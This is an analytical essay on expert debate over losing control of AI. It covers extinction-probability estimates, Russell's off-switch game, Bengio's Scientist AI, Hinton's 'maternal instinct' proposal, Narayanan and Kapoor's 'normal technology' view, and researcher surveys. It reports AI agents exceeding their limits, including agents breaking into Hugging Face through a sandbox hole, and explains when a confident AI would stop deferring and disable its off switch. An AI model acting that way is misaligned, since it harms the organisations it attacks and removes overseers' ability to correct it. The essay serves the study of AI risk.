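Hinton has given several estimates of the danger, and Tegmark has given one that seems much higher. The figures come from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), BetaKit, IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and CBS News.

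| Speaker | Date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton | 2026, at a Toronto conference | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | "Optimistically", below 15% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Tegmark | September 2026 | People lose control of AI | The next few decades | "Way above 50%" if companies race without restraint |

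Hinton's similar figures cover different periods. If the yearly risk stayed the same, 10% over ten years would become about 27% over thirty, well above his earlier 10–20%. Either he has become more worried or he thinks the next decade is the most dangerous. In September, though, he only called a figure reasonable, which is weaker than making his own forecast.

Tegmark's estimate isn't really comparable with Hinton's, because it covers loss of control, which people might survive, and assumes a "completely unfettered race". Christiano's figures show how much such a condition can matter. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if laboratories build as fast as they can. He may have changed his mind, but he could also believe both if he expects something to slow the laboratories down.

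Bengio and his co-authors give no probability. They describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and its severity as extreme, and argue that people should assess such risks carefully before taking them. Huang complained that Hinton's 10% estimate was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Hinton largely agrees, and has told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

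The structure of the argument may explain why people who find it convincing still give fairly low numbers. Suppose someone thinks the first premise is 60% likely, and that each of the others is 60% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%

This person thinks each step is more likely true than false, but that the argument as a whole is probably wrong. Hinton's position may be similar. In November he said he wasn't a doomer, because he doesn't think AI will necessarily wipe people out, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026).

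### Where experts disagree

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, says that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". It says that losing control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree about each of these conditions. Those who find the scenario implausible argue either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

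The Report judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. Some of this was soon out of date, given the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents five months later. But the Report uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and the attack wasn't one of those.

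The four premises don't cover deployment, which leaves critics another objection. They could accept that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals and that nobody could restrain it once it was released, and still expect people to be sensible enough not to connect it to banks and power stations. The Report describes commercial and strategic pressure to deploy it anyway, since safeguards take time and money and early adopters expect a lasting advantage.

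Hinton, unlike some of his allies, expects a warning. He told The Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl", such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that stops payments for a week, might come this year or next. He thought the world would recover and its leaders would come to their senses. Founders who expect failures to appear while people can still correct them could agree with much of this.

### Russell's remedy: machines that are unsure what people want

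Russell wants machines that try to do what people value but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine might let people switch it off, because it would take their wish to do so as a sign that it was about to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues tested this reasoning with a simple game.

A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to them.

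Suppose the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 5% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

If it waits, and the person always decides correctly, they will allow the good action and prevent the bad one:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

Waiting is better by 1, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The paper's main result is that deferring to the person is always the best choice as long as the robot thinks the action might be good or bad and the person never errs.

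People do err, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they will sometimes veto the good action and sometimes allow the bad one. The expected value of waiting becomes:

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−20) = 9.5 − 10.5e

The robot expects more than 8.5 from waiting only if the person's error rate, e, is below about 9.5%. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot expects 8.975 from waiting and defers. If the person errs 20% of the time, it expects 7.4 and ignores them. Most of the loss comes from the person vetoing good actions, because good actions are much more common than bad ones. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but reaches a similar conclusion. In its example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

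The robot's tolerance for human error also depends on how confident it is. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20:

| Robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

As the robot learns what people want, it has less reason to listen to them. That is harmless if it has learned correctly, but people most need to be able to switch off a robot that is confident and wrong. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites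 an essay on what is now called the "problem of fully updated deference", which is that a machine that has learned all it can from people gains nothing more by deferring to them.

A designer could keep the robot permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and people's errors "typically not realistic", and works out what the robot would do under any other assumptions. This more general analysis still assumes that the robot's goal is what is best for the person, which training can't guarantee according to the second premise. The game shows that a machine with this goal could have a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show how to build one.

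### Bengio's remedy: AI without goals

Bengio would avoid the problem of wrong goals by building AI that has no goals. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Such a system could help scientists and could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, an operator might set a limit of 0.1% on the chance of serious harm. If an agent then proposed to delete a database and the Scientist AI estimated the chance at 3%, the deletion would not go ahead.

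A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make the ones that come true because people believe them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop prediction-only AI, addresses this by proposing never to reward the system for the consequences of its answers. LawZero would also teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. The paper argues mathematically that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. This is stronger support than most safety proposals have, but the guarantee depends on those conditions being met, and this account relies on LawZero's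 own summary.

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to their Scientist AI. Anyone could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. The system and user together would then have goals, even though the system alone would have none. Bengio and colleagues would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this, so part of the problem of control would become one of controlling people.

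Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must also be "at least as smart" as the agent it checks, according to TRT World. LawZero had about $30 million at the time, far less than the leading companies spend, and he hoped that a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or laboratories to pay for a full-scale version. He acknowledges that most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents, as Infobae reported in *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

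Even so, the work has made Bengio more hopeful. In January 2026, he said he had felt desperate three years earlier but was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. His view on whether the problem has a technical solution is closer to the founders' than his reputation suggests, but he disagrees with them about what to do before that solution exists. In November, he wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

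### Hinton's remedy: AI that cares for people

Hinton has largely given up on keeping superintelligence obedient. He supports a ban on developing it but thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it cares about people more than it cares about itself. At a conference in August 2025, he again cited a mother and her baby as "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025).

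He expects AI to want to keep running and gain control, as the third premise says. But by the same reasoning, he argues, a system that cared about people would resist losing that care, because without it people might die. Most such systems, he said, "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". He also thinks that only caring systems could protect people from AI systems that don't care.

This would work only if developers could instil the instinct correctly, and the second premise gives reasons to doubt that. Evolution took millions of years and many failures to bond mothers to their babies, while developers might get only one attempt with a superintelligence. If they instilled something slightly different, such as a wish to keep people safe at the expense of everything else, the system would protect that goal as firmly as the intended one.

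A baby has very little control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but it can't choose where they live or overrule her about medicine. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is close to delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for people. Altman and Amodei say they want people to keep more authority than that. Hinton would presumably answer that a baby's level of control is the most people can expect once AI is far more intelligent than they are.

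He doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He told his audience in Toronto that the idea was "the best I can do here, so far". According to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), he also thinks developers should have to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines.

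## Academics who doubt that control is the main problem

Hinton and Bengio both expect somebody to build an AI more capable than people, and ask how anyone could restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the wrong question. Other academics worry more about AI that does exactly what a company or government tells it to than about AI that disobeys. These critics mostly agree with founders that people can control AI, but they don't think the founders' companies should control it.

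### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to change the economy profoundly over decades. They think people can stay in charge of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They think the debate should be about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of their power from tools. A modern engineer has much the same brain as a prehistoric hunter but can dam a river. So they compare AI with people using AI, and doubt that AI alone will get far ahead of such people at many real tasks. Chess is an exception, because a grandmaster with a chess program can hardly do better than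 play the program's moves. But they think few jobs depend so heavily on fast calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a two-step process in which AI becomes more capable and its capability then brings it power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will get power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let AI become more capable but limit its power. An AI might plan a hospital's drug orders better than any pharmacist, for example, but have no means of placing them. The distinction between capability and power is useful, but some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power, since an AI that is good enough at hacking can obtain permissions that nobody gave it.

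Their second reason for calm is that institutions adopt technology slowly. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to use it well all take time. Electricity barely affected American productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The failure shows why hospitals should be cautious, but also that they aren't always, since they were already using the tool.

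For control, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- Auditors test a system before anyone relies on it, and again at intervals.
- The system gets only the access that its task requires, a rule that security engineers call "least privilege".
- If it malfunctions, it defaults to a safe state, and a "circuit breaker" stops it when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the sudden crash of May 2010.
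- Where possible, people can reverse what it does.

They don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver would soon stop checking carefully or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. Instead, they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They are more confident about this than most founders, but they avoid the hardest case by denying that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is a coherent idea.

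Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with founders about who should control AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so a developer can't prevent fraud by training its model to refuse. Email filters, browsers and trained staff are better placed to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore leave much of the control with the organisations that use AI and the regulators of each industry. Their analysis excludes military AI, a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to give AI power quickly and secretly.

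### What is wrong with forecasts of extinction

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their 2025 essay why they distrust such estimates.

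A forecast of extinction by AI is a personal judgement, because there are no comparable past cases and no precise model to base it on. Such judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and a poker player can work out the odds of a flush from the cards left in the pack.

This causes trouble when someone uses them to choose a policy. Suppose a safety rule costs C and would prevent a disaster that costs L and has probability p. The rule is worth having if:

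p × L > C

If the loss from a catastrophe is a hundred times the cost of a rule that would prevent it, the rule is worthwhile when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%. A forecaster who puts the probability at 10% will find that the benefit is ten times the cost, while one who puts it at 0.1% will find that it is a tenth. The result is mostly the forecaster's opinion, even though the calculation looks objective. The loss is no easier to estimate than the probability, because it depends partly on how much weight someone gives to people who haven't been born. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a rule intended to reduce the risk might increase it.

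They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement now can reveal whether a war will happen.

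The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. The asteroid example supports this objection. Astronomers kept measuring because a 2% chance of impact was too high to ignore, and they could expect an answer years before the possible impact. Researchers have no comparable way to measure misalignment, and the decisive evidence might come too late.

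Without good evidence for the probability of extinction, nobody can claim that it is low, either. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also expects people to survive in the median outcome, so Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't contradict Hinton's. They disagree with him mainly about how much policy should depend on a danger that nobody can measure.

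Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, argues that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin (Talking Points Memo, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*). A programmer's estimate of the chance of an engineered plague, for instance, is only as reliable as the programmer's knowledge of biology. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting.

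### LeCun's case against slowing down

LeCun is the best-known scientist to dismiss the fear of an AI takeover. By autumn 2026 he was speaking as the founder of AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded".

His main reason is technical. LeCun told students in Paris that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are very limited and will not lead to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. He prefers "world models", which build an internal picture of their surroundings and predict how it will change. In Seoul in October, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces what people already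 know. He added that an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many fields, and that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

Software is an awkward exception, because writing and attacking software are closely related skills, and OpenAI's agents needed no other skills to break into Hugging Face. LeCun also wants to build machines that understand the world better than language models do. If he succeeds, the weakness of language models will no longer be a reason for calm, and he will have to rely on gradual progress and safety standards. Christiano also believed for years that progress would be fairly gradual and that people would make AI safe, yet in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI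 pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Jets are safe partly because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, a system close to the law Amodei proposed in November.

LeCun thinks concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than AI itself. In October 2023 he told Tegmark on X that if campaigns about catastrophic risk succeeded, a few companies would end up controlling AI, which would be the real catastrophe. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta was giving away its models while its rivals kept theirs private, so the argument suited his employer, though it still deserves an answer. LeCun agrees with Altman and Amodei that developers can keep AI under control, but he opposes rules that might leave only companies like theirs able to develop it.

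### Present harms and corporate power

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs an independent research institute, reject the terms of this debate. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands.

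Bender and Gebru treat AI as a product that companies control and should answer for. They disagree with founders about how companies use that control and who is left without it. Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly rejects disabled applicants. The agency can switch it off, so the software isn't out of control in the sense that worries Hinton. But the applicants can't switch it off, and they may not learn why it rejected them.

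Bender made a related complaint about the news coverage of Coxon's resignation, lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The essay observes that journalists listened in awe to people from the industry, whether they were promising wonders or predicting doom, and labelled the industry's critics sceptics. Engineers who build language models are experts on how the models work, but not necessarily on what they will do to a society.

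The claim that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms is harder to establish. Legislators have limited time, and work on superintelligence leaves less of it for benefits software. But alarm about AI could make them more willing to regulate it. Some measures, such as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, would help with both present and future harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licences to build powerful AI or banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. They argue that such rules would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The rules would also let fewer outside researchers study the models closely. They think that if AI is a normal technology, its most serious harms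 will come from people and companies pursuing their own interests, and that concentrating control would make those harms worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their remedy, making powerful models widely available, could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one were possible. Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, a private research organisation, thinks even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would give its users immense power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He argues that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. If he is right, spreading AI widely would reduce the power of a few companies but give more people the means to do terrible damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against this at later stages, for example by controlling the materials and equipment needed for a biological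 weapon. Whether this is enough depends on how much AI helps defenders as well as attackers.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor share with their opponents

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters, so AI could well surpass them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability isn't limited by biology, because people can use AI too.

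That reply makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting difficult to refute. If an AI forecast elections better than any team, a team could copy its forecasts and match its accuracy. But people who only copy an AI are like ministers who approve every recommendation because they can't judge it, so equal scores wouldn't show that they were in control. The prediction about persuasion is also narrower than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. An AI that regularly talked bank staff into giving away their passwords would be better evidence against the prediction.

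In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that testing often misses misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They also wanted independent audits, and warned that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic.

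They still disagree about how long ordinary controls will work. The *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but would rely more on other controls. The disagreement depends on when each side expects "strong AGI", which the statement defines roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for it ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it soon, because they think building it would require slow learning from the real world. They accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

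### Whether the 2026 incidents fit

A security engineer would recognise much of what went wrong in 2026, such as the hole in OpenAI's sandbox and the alert that didn't stop the test. OpenAI's later rule for pausing after a severe alert is a circuit breaker of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Careless management doesn't count against their view either, since they point out that steamboat operators, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. But a normal technology can kill a great many people before regulation has that effect.

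The timing of the attack on Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. They had argued that AI's risks arise mainly when organisations deploy it, so the speed of development matters less. But the model that drove the attack was an internal one that OpenAI was still testing, and it could harm another company without first being adopted by a hospital or bank. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a great deal of computing power already counts as deployment. In that case, deployment can happen in an afternoon inside one company, and slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

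They had also imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, they wrote, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took orders too literally would never be given an important job. This argument works only if somebody is monitoring the robot. In 2026, AI systems broke into other organisations to complete their tasks, and several developers took months to notice.

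Narayanan and Kapoor named recursive self-improvement as one development that would make them more likely to be wrong. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic a year later falls well short of AI improving itself without people, but "nowhere close" has become harder to defend. They would still expect the outside world to limit what a self-improving system could do, though the agents that reached the internet in July had got past the first of those limits.

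## What surveys of AI researchers show

Four surveys from 2023 and 2024 reached thousands of AI researchers, and each compared those in companies with those in universities. The two groups gave much the same answers about losing control of AI, but they disagreed more about whether companies deserve trust.

### Who answered

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to addressing control itself. It reports how far 111 AI experts agreed with nine statements, including that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives researchers' probability estimates for various outcomes, including human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what researchers said when asked to name the one thing about AI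 that worried them most. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* covers, among other things, how far experts trust companies and the government.

| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | Whom the organisers contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal |
| Field | Probably mid-2024 | 111 | Mainly authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, plus PhD students and members of an AI safety fellowship |
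| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Authors of AI papers on a site where researchers post work before publication |
| Pew Research Center | August–October 2024 | 1,013 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, living in the United States |

These surveys can be used to test whether working for an AI company goes with confidence about control, but not whether founding one does, because none of them samples founders as a group or reports their answers separately. Some founders who still write papers might have received an invitation. "Industry" in these surveys mostly means employees, and it can include engineers at firms that use AI without building the most advanced systems. Employees may also disagree with the person who runs their company, as Hubinger and Amodei seem to when they describe the risk of disaster. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence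 Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided over the risks of recursive improvement. It draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, but they too were speaking as researchers, not as founders.

All the respondents answered before the incidents of 2026. Someone who believed in 2024 that people could always switch off an AI may have changed their mind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

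### Whether people can always switch AI off

Field took his statements from the objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews about the risk of extinction. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for the four that bear most directly on control:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
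| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly less confident than academics that they could always turn AI off, but the difference is too small to mean much.

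Field gives the size of each group as a percentage. A calculation from his figures, which isn't in the paper, suggests that these percentages describe 86 people, not 111: about 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7, rounded), so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

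In groups this small, a few unusual answers can move an average a long way. The standard error estimates how much the difference between two averages would vary by chance. If the answers have a standard deviation of s, which measures how spread out they are, and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the standard error is:

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard deviation for the statement about turning AI off is 1.32 across the whole sample. For industry and academics, this gives:

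1.32 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.39

The gap between industry and academics is 0.22, or about 0.6 standard errors. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they doubt that chance explains it. Safety researchers were 1.64 below academics (about 3.1 standard errors) and 1.42 below industry (about 2.3), so chance is a poor explanation for either gap. Industry and academics don't differ by more than 1.3 standard errors on any of the nine statements.

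The sample included only 14 people from industry, too few to show that the two groups agree. The true industry average could plausibly be anywhere from about one point below the academics' average to about half a point above it. A survey would need many more company researchers to rule out a moderate difference.

The safety researchers' answers are more distinctive, but they come from only seven people. None of them agreed with the statement. Their average of 9/7 means that either five strongly disagreed and two disagreed, or six strongly disagreed and one was neutral. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People work on safety research in both companies and universities, so the one clear division in these data doesn't separate the two.

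Field concludes that experts hold one of two views. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" believe that it won't have its own goals, that people can turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These views correlated with preferences about how soon to build AGI. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8.

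The correlations are real, but experts may not divide neatly into two camps. The clusters come from a network that links beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, and beliefs can be correlated without people falling into two distinct groups. At least 20% of the experts must have held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. These two beliefs are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

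Respondents more familiar with safety research were also more likely to doubt that AI can be controlled. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Worried people may read more about safety, so this doesn't establish that learning about it makes people worry. In the same survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary news article. None changed people's answers significantly.

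The paper contradicts itself about how many experts knew of instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it "well" or "fairly well", while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the idea, but fewer than the abstract implies. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so many accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term.

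### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues asked 661 researchers for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered the same question about "future AI advances" in general, and their median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% in another group, which considered only the next 100 years.

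Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a cause in the question may have made the disaster easier to imagine. But the medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% on the control question. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, but it is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

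Academic and industry researchers both had a median of 5% for extinction, though two groups can share that median even if many more people in one of them answer 20%. Grace and colleagues also asked how machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would affect humanity in the long run, and respondents divided 100% between five outcomes. Both groups had a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. Industry researchers expected somewhat more benefit from AI. Their median was 12.75% for an "extremely good" outcome and 30% for one that was good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% in academia.

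People who worked in industry were less likely to take part, and their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. If the company researchers who didn't respond were the most confident about AI, the survey would understate the difference between the groups, but the data can't show whether they were.

Researchers' answers to other questions support parts of both the founders' argument and the critics'. Of the respondents, 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to find out the true reasons for an AI system's choices, which would make oversight difficult. Russell's worry about machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want was rated a very important problem, or among the most important in the field, by 54%. But respondents didn't generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. They also estimated how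 likely some AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power, which is central to the argument that control may fail.

Experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet by 2026 mathematics was one of its strongest subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, and if the Claude-assisted proof announced in November 2026 is correct, the 30%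 estimate will look much too cautious. If experts disagree this much about mathematics, where everyone can recognise success, their estimates of the chance of extinction deserve even less trust.

The organisers ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024. In October 2025, they were still preparing the results, according to Katja Grace, who leads the survey, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. That round should show whether opinions changed in the year after the 2023 survey, but it too was run before the incidents of 2026.

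### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted the 3,718 free-text replies into categories. Only 3.4% were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology.

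The 3% figure is a poor measure of concern about control, because existential risk was only one of several relevant categories. Another 4.0% of replies were about alignment and control, 1.9% about a lack of human oversight in decisions, and 1.0% about people losing their agency to AI. Some replies belonged to more than one category, so the four categories together cover at most 10.3% of replies, which is close to the share for malicious use. Concern about control in this broad sense was therefore among the more common worries, though only a minority of replies raised it.

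In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, reports that about the same proportion of researchers in academia and industry were most worried about existential risk. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and to name as their main worry hype (7%, against 4% of the others) or jobs (9%, against 7%). Similar shares in each sector thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks. Company researchers therefore seem more impatient with public anxiety, but this survey provides no evidence that they worry less about extinction.

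What respondents worried about most varied more with what they expected of AI than with where they worked. About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. Of that group, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable.

### The dispute over wording

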